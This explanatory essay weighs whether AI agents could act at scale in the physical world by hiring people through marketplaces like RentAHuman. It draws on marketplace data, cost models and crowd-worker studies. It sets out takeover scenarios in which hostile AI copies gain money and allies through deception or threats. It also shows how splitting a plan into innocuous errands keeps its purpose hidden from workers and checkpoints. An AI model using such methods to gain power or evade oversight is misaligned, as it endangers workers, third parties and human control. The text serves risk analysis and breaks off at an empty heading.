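# Can AI Systems Act at Scale in the Physical World by Hiring People?

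## What does it mean for AI to act through hired people, and what is disputed?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as posting a job or sending a payment. Agents mostly act inside computers, where they edit files, fill in web forms and send messages. They can also affect the physical world by paying people and firms to do things there. A human-task marketplace is a website where software can post such jobs, choose workers and pay them.

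People who study AI risk disagree about how much AI's ability to hire people matters. Optimists think it gives AI only a limited way to act, because hired labour is slow, costly, easy to trace and subject to the workers' judgement. Others answer that software can place many small, harmless-looking jobs at once, which can add up to something large. Human organisers hired strangers long before software could, so the terms used here cover both cases. The organiser is whoever decides on the job and pays for it, whether a person, a state or an AI agent. An intermediary is a person, firm or service that carries out part of the organiser's plan. An errand is one bounded task in the physical world that an intermediary does for pay.

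### One errand, from posting to payment

Suppose an AI agent is compiling a directory of shops in a town and needs a current photograph of one shopfront, but the newest picture it can find is three years old.

The agent begins by posting a listing with the address, the deadline, the fee and a description of what the picture must show. Before that, somebody has to open an account, put money in it and let the agent spend it. In their review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) stress that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. They describe an agent as a combination of the model, the software around it (the "harness", which supplies tools, memory, credentials and limits), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. In the shopfront case, the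 model drafts the listing and the harness holds the payment details, perhaps with a spending cap or a rule that a person must approve each purchase. The agent's owner can therefore stop the errand at this stage. The company that supplies the model can also stop it by training the model to refuse or by cutting off access, and the marketplace can do so by rejecting the listing or closing the account.

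Next the agent chooses a worker. If everyone in the town ignores the errand, no one takes the photograph. The fill rate is the share of offered worker places that people take up. The marketplace can also bar a worker or require proof of identity.

An AI agent that has hired someone to photograph a shop tells them to stand across the road, get the whole sign in, and make sure the opening hours on the door are legible. The worker can ask what the picture is for, and can drop out if the answer is odd or never comes. Scrutiny means checking an errand's purpose in this way and being ready to refuse or report it. Few people would scrutinise a request for a picture of a shop, and here they would be right not to. But the request would read the same if the organiser had a bad reason for wanting the picture. A worker who never learns the purpose is an unwitting intermediary.

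The errand can involve people who have no dealings with the organiser, such as a shopkeeper who objects or a police officer who asks questions. Zhu and Cai distinguish these people from the user who delegates authority, because they bear the consequences of an agent's action without having agreed to it or having any control over it.

The worker then has to prove the job is done, usually by uploading the photograph. The agent must judge whether it shows the right shop and was taken today. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. In the work they reviewed, they found better evidence that agents can take more kinds of action than that anyone can verify the results. A photograph is a kind of outside evidence, but it comes from the worker, who wants the fee. The worker can still end the errand by sending nothing, and the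 agent can reject a bad picture and ask the marketplace to arbitrate.

Payment is the last step, and the marketplace, bank or card company can hold the money or freeze the account. The worker has already taken the photograph by then, so a frozen payment hurts the worker and hampers the next errand but does not undo this one. The accounts, payments, messages and logs form the attribution trail, the records that link an errand to its organiser.

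Many people could have stopped this errand, but hardly any of them knew its purpose. The owner may have known, and the agent's logs may record it, but the marketplace had only a listing, the bank had only a record of a small transfer, and the worker saw only a shop.

### Four senses of scale

One photograph changes very little, so the dispute is about what happens at scale. "Scale" can mean at least four things, which strain different parts of the process.

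Acting at scale can mean completing many tasks, such as having hired people take a thousand photographs over a year. This requires money and a steady supply of willing people, and little else if the tasks are alike.

Scale can mean doing many tasks at once, such as having a thousand photographs taken at shops in one afternoon. This may cost the same in total as spreading the work over a longer period, but the organiser needs a thousand people who are free at the same hour and near the right shops. Software can message a thousand people at once more easily than a human manager can, but it has no such advantage in making them available.

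Acting through hired people can mean coordinating errands that depend on one another. For example, one worker photographs a shop to show that it is open, a second buys a lamp there, a third collects it and a fourth delivers it. If the second worker buys the wrong lamp, the third and fourth waste their time. The organiser has to find, instruct, check and sequence the workers, and this coordination overhead can exceed the effort of the work itself.

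Scale can also mean duration, such as covering the same street every week for eight months. Zhu and Cai use "temporal persistence" to describe whether an agent's objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive across steps and interruptions, and they warn against treating these as one thing. An agent with excellent notes may lose its account, or it may keep the account and lose track of what it promised to whom. A longer operation also gives other people more time to notice a pattern and leaves a longer attribution trail.

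An organiser can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, showing that an agent can place five hundred orders for photographs at once does not show whether it could coordinate four strangers to get a lamp across town.

### Capability, power and what institutions are supposed to do

Hired labour matters to the wider argument about AI because it bears on the distinction between capability and power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use these terms instead of "intelligence", which they consider too vague to measure on a single scale. Capability is what a system can do, while power is "the ability to modify one's environment". They give the example of people today, who differ little in biology from their distant ancestors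 but can alter the planet's climate because they have knowledge and tools that their ancestors lacked.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control of AI as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They say that people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and so focus on alignment, the attempt to make a powerful system act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent rising capability from giving AI systems more power.

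Their reasons are mostly about institutions. Organisations let an AI system make consequential decisions only after it has done well with lesser ones. One of their examples is a robot sent to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, it would be shut down and redesigned immediately. Firms can use tools that predate AI, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each actor only the access its task requires. Larger decisions are subject to financial controls and safety regulation. The two also expect companies that control AI poorly to do badly in the market. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

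Most of these controls belong to whoever deploys the AI, which weakens the argument when the AI hires people for errands. A conscientious owner can cap an agent's spending at twenty dollars, but if the owner is careless or means harm, the only checks left are those of the marketplace, the payment firm and the worker. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should sit downstream of the model, where an attacker has to act. Their case for limited power therefore depends on how well those checks work, which the essay does not examine for hired people.

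In September 2025, they restated the thesis in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they renamed after the essay. They wrote that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so no system can remove these limits by improving its own design. They also separated their economic argument, that adoption will be slow, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without first solving alignment. A reader can accept either argument without the other. In a footnote, they conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

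Their next long essay on risk, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), proposes ways to build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks, without extraordinary state powers. It also discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is awkward for a position that relies on institutions doing their part. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their main essays up to August 2026. The recent ones deal with agent reliability, software engineering, legal services and AI research, and hired workers are not the stated subject of any of them.

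### Slow, costly, traceable, limited by scrutiny

The optimist claim about errands bundles four separate claims, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them unevenly.

They argue at length that AI will change the economy slowly. Inventors devise methods, firms turn them into products, people adopt the products and organisations rearrange themselves, with a speed limit at each stage. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These delays don't slow down an organiser who wants one photograph, because taking it requires no new products or reorganisation. Their capability-reliability gap is more relevant: agents that can sometimes do a task often cannot do it dependably, and mistakes in the real world are too serious for agents to learn freely by trial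 and error. Their examples are booking travel and customer service, which are much like hiring a stranger. The gap may be closing. Zhu and Cai, whose review runs to the end of August 2026, report substantial gains by agents that operate computers, but also the developers' own admissions that reliability remains limited.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay gives no price for hired help. The closest it comes is a remark that, in outsourcing, stating unambiguously what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the work. This coordination overhead should be greater for the four-person lamp delivery than for the photograph. Marketplace data is needed to determine what errands actually cost.

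The two discuss attribution when they compare transport with social media, but they don't claim that errands leave a trail investigators can follow. When a vehicle fails and someone gets hurt, people can usually connect the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, the connection is so hard to establish that researchers still disagree about it. Errands could resemble either case. A single incident with one payment behind it is like the vehicle failure, while a slow effect with nine hundred small contributors is more like social media.

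The claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay most relevant to scrutiny is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to persuasion tests in which subjects lose nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity, because such tests reveal little about whether AI could talk people into dangerous tasks. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have falsified or soon will. Even if the persuasion prediction is right, it matters only for errands that look bad to the person doing them, because an ordinary fee is enough for the rest. The photographer, for example, is acting in her own interest because she gets paid.

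Another passage in the same essay weakens the scrutiny claim. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing attack in which an attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets and writes personalised emails to trick employees. They point out that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from composition, the combining of small tasks into a larger effect, and only the attacker's code contains the plan. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from phishing, so they conclude that model refusals cannot be the main defence against misuse.

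Much of this still holds if a hired person takes the model's place, since the photographer does not have the plan either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw that inference, and people do have advantages over a model that receives one request. They can look around, remember what the same client wanted last week and worry about getting into trouble. How much those advantages help is an empirical question, but anyone who accepts the phishing argument should hesitate to rely on the judgement of individual workers. The essay's remedy is to strengthen defences close to the target, such as email filters, or screening when someone tries to buy dangerous materials.

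### The case that hired hands are enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is an early source for the opposing view. As Holden Karnofsky summarises its sixth chapter, Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan humans, hack into software across the world, manipulate people and quickly gain wealth for itself or its human allies. Such an AI would have little trouble finding people to do tasks for it.

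Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous without superhuman abilities. His 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they were hostile and cooperated with one another. He adapts his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a study of how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He places this around 2036 and describes Cotra's report as a bounding exercise.

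Karnofsky lists ways these copies could act without bodies: controlling robots and military equipment remotely, making money from research and trading, and gaining human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could sign contracts and pay for purchases themselves, dealing with any human willing to do business. He also disputes that such activity would be traceable, suggesting that a single AI that recruits a few people and rents computing power might look from outside like humans running a trading business.

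Karnofsky's arithmetic increases the number of planners but not the number of physical workers. Three hundred million AI copies could write listings and check photographs all day, but each photograph would still need a person in the street to take it. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described non-specialist, raises a related doubt about whether anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of radically new workers arriving within about a year. It still treats Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible, and suggests that the conclusion does not depend on such large numbers. Most of the humans in Karnofsky's scenario are allies with a lasting commitment, whereas someone paid to photograph a shop owes the organiser nothing afterwards. Evidence about paid errands therefore tests only part of his scenario.

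The 2026 critic of Narayanan and Kapoor argues that intelligence has always gone together with the power to change one's surroundings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has objected that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. The critic answers that powerful people hire clever ones, and otherwise need courage and goals. Computers, the critic says, need no courage, will receive goals by default, and "can hire both people and other AIs". In this argument, hiring is how capability turns into power, but the critic mentions it in only half a sentence and doesn't discuss what it would cost or who would refuse to be hired.

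The same essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and nothing about AI. That reply is weaker for errands, which have to pass through some institutions, such as marketplaces, banks or employers. A more sympathetic response, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on the risks of scale, meaning the risks of doing things at greater volume and speed than has ever been possible.

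Narayanan and Kapoor place the limits on AI outside the machine, and a hired worker, who takes time, wants money and may say no, would seem to be one of those limits. The critic instead sees the worker as the machine's way past them. Both views could be right, but for different tasks.

### Adding up, and the single decisive errand

Arguments about hired errands often shift between the claim that many trivial errands can add up to a large effect and the claim that a single errand at the right place and time could have one. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Kasirzadeh's similar distinction between "decisive" AI catastrophes, where an uncontrollable system openly takes over, and "accumulative" ones, where lesser harms build up until society collapses. The distinction is also useful for errands, though they are far smaller.

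An organiser could map every vacant shop in a city by hiring a thousand people to photograph one address each. Whether that works depends on fees, fill rates, the share of bad pictures and the effort of combining them. Other jobs need only one person, such as a courier bringing the one component an idle factory needs to restart. That delivery would still be worthwhile if the organiser paid fifty times the normal rate and waited three weeks. Its success depends on whether someone will take the job and whether anybody at the factory gate checks the parcel.

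Evidence that marketplaces are slow or expensive therefore weakens the case that many tasks can add up to a large effect, but it has almost no bearing on whether a single errand can have one. Scrutiny tends to be a bigger obstacle to the single errand. When an errand has large consequences, the worker has more to notice and whoever guards the target has a reason to check. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor would counter biological threats with screening at the point of purchase. Such screening can miss a series of orders that each look routine.

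One plan can also depend on both claims. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems gather money, property and allies over a long period and then go on the offensive together, so small gains must accumulate and the final move must succeed. A finding against either claim would weaken the case for the route through hired people, but not for the other routes he lists, which are hacked servers and robots that AI systems already operate.

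## How fast, cheap and reliable is a hired errand?

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Financial Express reported that its founder, Alexander Liteplo, was an engineer at a cryptocurrency project and built the site with several AI coding agents. Researchers and journalists have looked at it more closely than at its rivals, which have very few listings.

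A person can post a job through the website, and an agent can post one through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The errand then runs much like the shopfront photograph. The marketplace holds the fee in escrow until the poster approves the work, according to *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman's home page in December 2026.

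### Twelve thousand places, few of them filled

Security researchers who were mainly studying abusive listings and how to screen them out collected 303 RentAHuman listings posted between 5 and 20 February 2026. The listings offered 12,049 worker places, and posters had submitted 99 of the listings (32.7%) through the programming interface or MCP. The median pay on offer was $25 per worker. According to the researchers' figures, little hiring took place.

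The totals in their paper are inconsistent. The researchers report in the text that workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4%, but a table lists a fill rate of 0.8%, which would be about 96 places. Either way, workers filled fewer than one place in forty. The number of applications is 50,953 in one part of the paper and 29,953 in another. The researchers also report that 14 listings, or 8.3% of the total, needed someone on site, but 14 of 303 is 4.6%. They may have counted only listings that gave a location, since 14 is 8.3% of 168.

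That rate is a poor guide to whether an ordinary errand gets filled, because a few very large listings strongly affect it. One poster offered 500 places at $1 each to people who would follow a social media account. If the poster hires nobody, that listing adds as many empty places as 500 unfilled one-person errands. Listings in the researchers' sample average about 40 places, while an errand like photographing a shop needs one person.

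The fill rate may also leave out work that people did. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. A poster can get free work this way because the worker does the task while applying, before any payment is due. The researchers think the practice is widespread, though they tested it only once. Posters who closed their listings carelessly could also account for the completed listings with no filled places.

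Errands drew plenty of willing people, with between 2.5 and 4.2 applications for every place, depending on which total is right. Listings posted through a programming interface drew applications from 4.8% of views, compared with 5.5% for those posted on the website. Yet posters filled 1.1% of the places they offered on the website, 0.4% of those offered through the programming interface and 0.3% of those offered through MCP. These fill rates come from the table with the lower overall rate, so the gap between them matters more than their exact size. Errands posted by software seem to have mostly stalled after people applied, when the poster had to choose someone and send them off.

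Posting errands took almost no time. One account connected through MCP put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another MCP account asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 that day, with a cold soft drink in hand. Someone who applied the next morning would be too late for an errand like this.

A listing that arrives through a programming interface may still be a person's idea, because people can use these interfaces directly. Nobody outside the marketplace can tell how many of these listings an AI agent came up with by itself. The researchers would also have missed any agent that registered as an ordinary web user, so they treat 32.7% as a minimum for automated accounts.

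### The count in May

Three months later, Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a larger snapshot for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). On 31 May, YeckehZaare found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on its rival Human Pages and none on another rival, GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

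YeckehZaare's coders excluded advertisements, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779 listings. Of these, 378 (48.5%) required some action in the physical world. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Advertised errands are therefore often withdrawn before anyone is paid, though not necessarily because a worker failed, since the poster may have changed their mind or found help elsewhere.

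In the snapshot, the posters of 676 of the 779 listings (87%) described themselves as "human", 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), published in the newspaper El País in October, reported these figures and Liteplo's view that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

The 87% is weak evidence, because users or the marketplace set the labels and outsiders cannot check them. In the February sample, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one posted through a programming interface. By May, either more agents were identifying themselves or the marketplace had become better at labelling them. A listing labelled "human" may still come from an agent, and a person may have told a labelled agent exactly what to post.

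Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75.0% called for physical action, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. If the difference held up, it would support the idea, which YeckehZaare offers as a hypothesis, that software hires people mainly for what it cannot do itself. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of them were research fieldwork, so a few busy accounts could have produced the difference.

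Posters often asked workers to do more than the errand itself. They asked for photographs in 37.1% of listings, proof of identity in 30.9% and video in 26.6%, and 19.4% involved repeated work or checks. Being paid $25 for five minutes outside a shop is less generous if the worker also has to travel there, film the visit and give identity details to a stranger. The coders recorded what posters asked for, so the data do not include waiting times, completion rates or actual earnings.

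### Why sign-ups say little about finished work

RentAHuman's membership has grown far larger than any of these counts. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of the launch, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. On 11 February the site displayed nearly 392,000 people, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026). In *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of his investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims 500,000 users in two weeks. By December the home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. If "users" and "profiles" mean roughly the same thing, well over half of these people joined in the first two weeks, when the site was in the news.

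Joining takes a few minutes and carries no obligation. Some people signed up out of curiosity, some have probably forgotten that they did, and one person can make several profiles. The technology site Gizmodo, cited by Teletica, reported that only a fraction of the early members had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, which they needed at the time to get paid.

At one point in the early weeks, the site's own counters showed 164,457 people for hire but only 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people per agent. They also showed 11,009 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks, which is far more than the 303 and 980 listings that researchers later retrieved. The counter may have counted each opening in a listing separately, or included listings that were gone by the time researchers looked.

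Liteplo's claimed $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue is no better a measure of errands. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, which people can pay for without ever doing a job, and the amount equals four cents per claimed user. A useful figure would be the share of posted errands that a worker finished and a poster paid for, along with the time each took. The home page instead gives the number of profiles, the number of countries those profiles list, and the number of publications that have featured the site.

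### What some errands paid

A few errands were completed. In October, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand for two hours in a square in central Budapest with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Someone in Porto earned €9 for walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Pérez Colomé, who reports both cases, could not establish what the Porto job was for. The Budapest job paid $35 an hour and the Porto job €54 an hour, not counting travel, which takes up most of the worker's time on a short errand.

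WIRED reporter Reece Rogers fared worse when he tried to earn money on the site. He offered himself at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs himself, including one that paid 50 cents for each flyer he put up. He took a taxi to collect the flyers, but his contact changed the meeting place on the way, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job he had looked at was advertising for AI start-ups.

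Supply was also a problem. In February, a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco went undone for days, although the site already had hundreds of thousands of members, the pay was well above the median in the February sample, and San Francisco is the marketplace's home city. Total membership was irrelevant to this errand, which needed one person near the parcel who had a free hour and trusted the poster to pay.

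These are anecdotes, and journalists had reason to pick strange ones. Together with the two samples, they put the price of most small jobs between $1 and about $100, but they provide almost no firm evidence about speed.

### How delivery and errand platforms do it

Delivery apps usually bring a meal within the hour because they sell one kind of errand, quote the price in advance and offer the job to couriers already working nearby. If one courier drops out, another can take over. On RentAHuman, the poster defines the errand, guesses a fee, waits for applicants and then chooses one. TaskRabbit, where people hire help with moving house or assembling furniture, falls between the two because customers pick from local workers who offer a known set of services and agree a time.

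The delivery app is also cheaper, because a courier can carry several orders on one trip and the restaurant often pays part of the cost. When someone is hired to photograph a single shopfront, the fee has to cover the whole trip.

RentAHuman accepts jobs almost anywhere, whereas delivery apps need many customers and couriers in the same area, which makes them strongest in cities and weak in the countryside. But RentAHuman's 787,000 profiles are spread over more than 100 countries, an average of under 8,000 per country. If one profile in a hundred belongs to someone who would work this week, that leaves fewer than 80 people per country. An organiser who needs photographs in one large city may find enough workers there, but one who needs a photograph in a particular village will probably have to pay for someone's travel and time.

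If its owner gives it an account and a means of payment, an AI agent can order a courier or a grocery delivery without using RentAHuman. The lamp that needed four coordinated strangers to move it could go across town by ordinary parcel service, and the driver wouldn't know that software had booked the trip. RentAHuman's poor record is therefore weak evidence about common errands, which established firms already do quickly and at a fixed price. It is better evidence about the odd jobs that those firms don't offer.

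### The cost of 1, 100 and 10,000 photographs

Suppose an organiser wants one usable photograph of each shop on a list. The fee is $25, the median from February, and marketplace and payment charges add 10%. Software costs 50 cents per attempt, for messages and for checking the photograph. One photograph in five is unusable, and the organiser pays for it anyway. Setting up the account and testing the instructions takes a person two hours at $50 an hour. Apart from the $25, these figures are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow and change.

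Each attempt then costs $28 ($25 + $2.50 + $0.50). Since four in five succeed, a usable photograph takes 1.25 attempts and costs $35 on average. Setup adds a one-time cost of $100.

To estimate the time, suppose that each listing has a 50% chance of finding a worker on any given day, and that the worker finishes the same day. If one photograph in five is unusable, the chance of getting a usable one on a given day is 40%. The organiser posts every listing on the first morning and reposts any that fail.

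| Photographs wanted | Total cost | Cost per photograph | Usable after five days | Last photograph arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $135 | $135 | 92% chance | after 2.5 days on average |
| 100 | $3,600 | $36 | about 92 | around day 11 |
| 10,000 | $350,100 | $35.01 | about 9,220 | around day 20 |

The cost per photograph falls steeply between 1 and 100 photographs and hardly at all after that, because setup is the only cost spread over the whole job. Software has already made posting and checking cheap, so more volume saves little on them. The worker's fee makes up most of the bill, and it does not fall with volume because later workers want as much as the first.

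Travel costs can also fall with volume. If the shops are next door to one another, a worker can photograph ten on one walk and might accept $5 for each, the price that one group of AI agents offered for photographs when the site opened. At that fee, a usable photograph costs $7.50 and the full 10,000 cost about $75,000. But if the shops are scattered over a whole country, the organiser pays for 10,000 journeys.

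Because the errands run in parallel, the time needed to get most of the photographs, unlike the cost, doesn't depend on the length of the list. The organiser has 92% of them after five days whether the list is long or short. Getting every photograph takes longer when the list is long, because there are more chances for one errand to fail five or ten times in a row. An organiser who needs only 9,000 of 10,000 shops can therefore stop after about five days instead of waiting for the errands that keep failing.

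The table's figures also hold only if there are enough workers. The first day's 5,000 photographs would require 1,000 people taking five each. If the city has only 50 willing people who take five a day, they produce 200 usable photographs a day, and the job lasts 50 days. The organiser can raise the fee to attract more people, but at $50 a picture the total is nearly $694,000. The example also leaves out the cost of instructing and supervising that many strangers.

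If the fill rate were as low as it was in February, offering 10,000 places would produce 240 hires and about 190 usable photographs at a rate of 2.4%, or 64 usable photographs at 0.8%. An empty place costs almost nothing once escrow returns the fee, so the organiser would keep most of the money, though the marketplace may require the full $250,000 in escrow first.

Errands like this are cheap by most standards. At $135, one photograph costs less than a tradesman's visit in many cities. The optimists' claim that hired labour is expensive is stronger for 10,000 errands, where the total of $350,000 would deter a hobbyist but probably not a company or a state. Their claim that hired labour is slow depends on the fill rate, which nobody has measured well.

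### A limit of the route, or a young market?

The February figures suggest a shortage of employers. Applicants outnumbered places by at least two to one, and posters hired almost none of the applicants. Many posters, like the start-ups Rogers came across, wanted publicity more than the work itself. Gizmodo found that Liteplo worked for one of the "real companies" he had named as customers. We can therefore infer little from this marketplace about what would happen if a serious buyer funded its listings and paid promptly.

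However, the applicants were mostly competing for jobs they could do from home. In the February sample, 91.7% of the listings for which the researchers give a figure allowed remote work, and a large number of applicants for a one-dollar online task is no evidence that people will travel across town for an errand. No study has measured the fill rate for physical errands. The parcel job that went undone in San Francisco suggests that the rate could be low for an awkward errand even when the fee is decent.

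The market has also had some time to mature. In the February sample, new listings settled at 10 to 15 a day after launch week. At that pace, another 1,000 to 1,500 would have appeared by the end of May. YeckehZaare's searches, which covered open and closed listings, returned 980. Every search limited to the recruiting category failed, so the count may have missed some listings and the market may have grown faster. But there is no sign of the steep growth that might follow if newness were all that held the market back.

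Liteplo expects the work to become more demanding. He told El País that the jobs are basic for now because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do. In its Y Combinator profile, the three-person company describes newer projects, including collecting data for robotics firms and a laundromat run by AI. If buyers like these come back every week, workers will have a reason to stay available, and a larger share of jobs should get filled.

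Demand for a marketplace like RentAHuman could also stay low even if AI systems can hire people through it. Most people who want something fetched or delivered can already use a company that does it, and an agent working for them can use the same company. That leaves the marketplace with unusual errands, such as walking in circles in front of a city hall, which few organisers need. For an organiser who does need one, the site's average fill rate matters much less than whether a suitable applicant lives nearby.

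## Do hired people notice a harmful purpose and refuse?

There are three checks on a harmful errand. The worker can report it or refuse it, even if they want the fee and live near the right place. The marketplace can remove the listing or close the account. The people the worker deals with on the errand, such as a shop assistant, a receptionist or a guard, can turn the worker away.

Researchers have mostly measured workers' judgement, usually on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for a few cents each. The results are an imperfect guide to what people will do when hired for physical jobs.

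### Running a stranger's program

In September 2010, Christin, Egelman and colleagues advertised a Mechanical Turk task as a chance to be paid for doing nothing (*It's All About The Benjamins*, 2011). Workers had to download a program and run it for an hour on a Windows computer without being told what it did. The program ran a timer and sent back some information about the computer. The researchers reposted the task every week for five weeks, raising the pay each time and turning away anyone they had already paid.

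| Pay | Viewed the task | Ran the program | Share of viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

The true shares may be higher, because the researchers counted only computers that reported back to their server. Some viewers who didn't run the program may have found the task dull or badly paid, rather than refusing on principle.

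Half of the downloads requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning and ask for permission, but the warning had no observable effect. About 70% of the people who answered a survey afterwards knew that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous, though all of them had just run one. Those who had earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher than those who had earned ten cents or less, so the extra money attracted people who were more aware of the risk.

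Workers did check the task, and on web forums they rated it as legitimate because the researchers paid on time and anti-virus software did not flag the program. Prompt payment is a reason to work for a client, but it doesn't show what the program does.

Participants had also clicked through a research consent form, and some probably trusted it. Christin and colleagues point out that a criminal could have written the same form, since the program came from a privately registered website and no university page mentioned the project. A bigger limitation is that the risk was mainly to the worker's own computer. Criminals do use hijacked computers to attack other people, but few workers would have thought of that. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people protect themselves than of whether they would knowingly hurt someone else.

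*Putting Out a HIT* (Kanich, Checkoway and Mowery, 2011) reported a similar result. Of the workers who finished the task, 38% also ran an optional program for a small bonus. The program was optional because Amazon's rules forbade clients to require workers to run one. Christin and colleagues had required workers to run theirs, and they posted their task five weeks in a row. If the rule already applied in 2010, Amazon didn't enforce it against them.

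### When the harm is visible

*Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2014) tested whether workers would harm a third party. The researchers hired 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk, at five cents a job, to interfere with a task that the researchers had posted themselves under another name. The first task sent workers to a second one, which asked them to type out the text in an image. In the plain version, workers only had to do this and then return to click a button, and 73.8% completed it.

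Other workers were asked to copy the details from a picture of a credit card and give them to the first client. When the card was an obvious computer-drawn fake with the name "Card Holder", 62.1% did so, which was not significantly different from the rate for the plain version. When the picture was a photograph of a real-looking card, 32.8% did.

Visible harm therefore cut participation roughly in half. An organiser who needed 100 people to copy the real-looking card would have to approach about 305, compared with 161 for the obvious fake. That makes a plan that needs many people somewhat harder to carry out, but it hardly protects the owner of a single card, whose number is exposed as soon as one worker copies it.

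The researchers also told workers to give wrong answers. When the handwriting was hard to read and could have said "fun" or "sun", 75.0% of workers completed a version that told them to type "sun", about the same as in the plain version. When the word was clearly "length" but the instructions still said to type "sun", significantly fewer workers completed the task. Of those who did, only 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed the correct word. The workers who typed the correct word had in effect refused the instruction, which an organiser would notice only by checking the results.

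Some workers wrote to the researchers about the suspicious task, but the paper gives no count of them, so it measures how many people dropped out but not how many would have warned someone. The missing count matters because a worker who reports the task could end it for everybody, while an organiser can replace one who only drops out.

Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, again found that about a third of workers were willing to pass on possibly sensitive information, and that paying more doubled that share. They see this as useful to people who design online tasks, because it puts a measurable cost on an attack. But reluctance that an organiser can overcome by raising the fee is a weaker safeguard than a firm refusal, especially when the fee starts at five cents.

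There is less evidence on physical errands. *Preserving Privacy in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) mentions that Teodoro and colleagues found workers hesitant about physical jobs that might be illicit, such as mailing lost phones to a service that promised to return them to their owners. The paper adds that workers' forums help to discourage such jobs, though the forums had reassured people about the unknown program in 2010.

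RentAHuman provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines a February sample of 303 listings from the site. One sought a software engineer to pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily team calls, with "discretion" required. A related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications, while the median listing drew 29. A listing for opening online accounts for the poster drew 87 applications from 841 views, or 10.3%. The site-wide rate was 5.3% or 9.0%, depending on which of the paper's two totals is right. Applying is free, and some applicants may have assumed the work was legitimate, but suspicious wording clearly didn't deter everyone.

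### Taking orders from a machine

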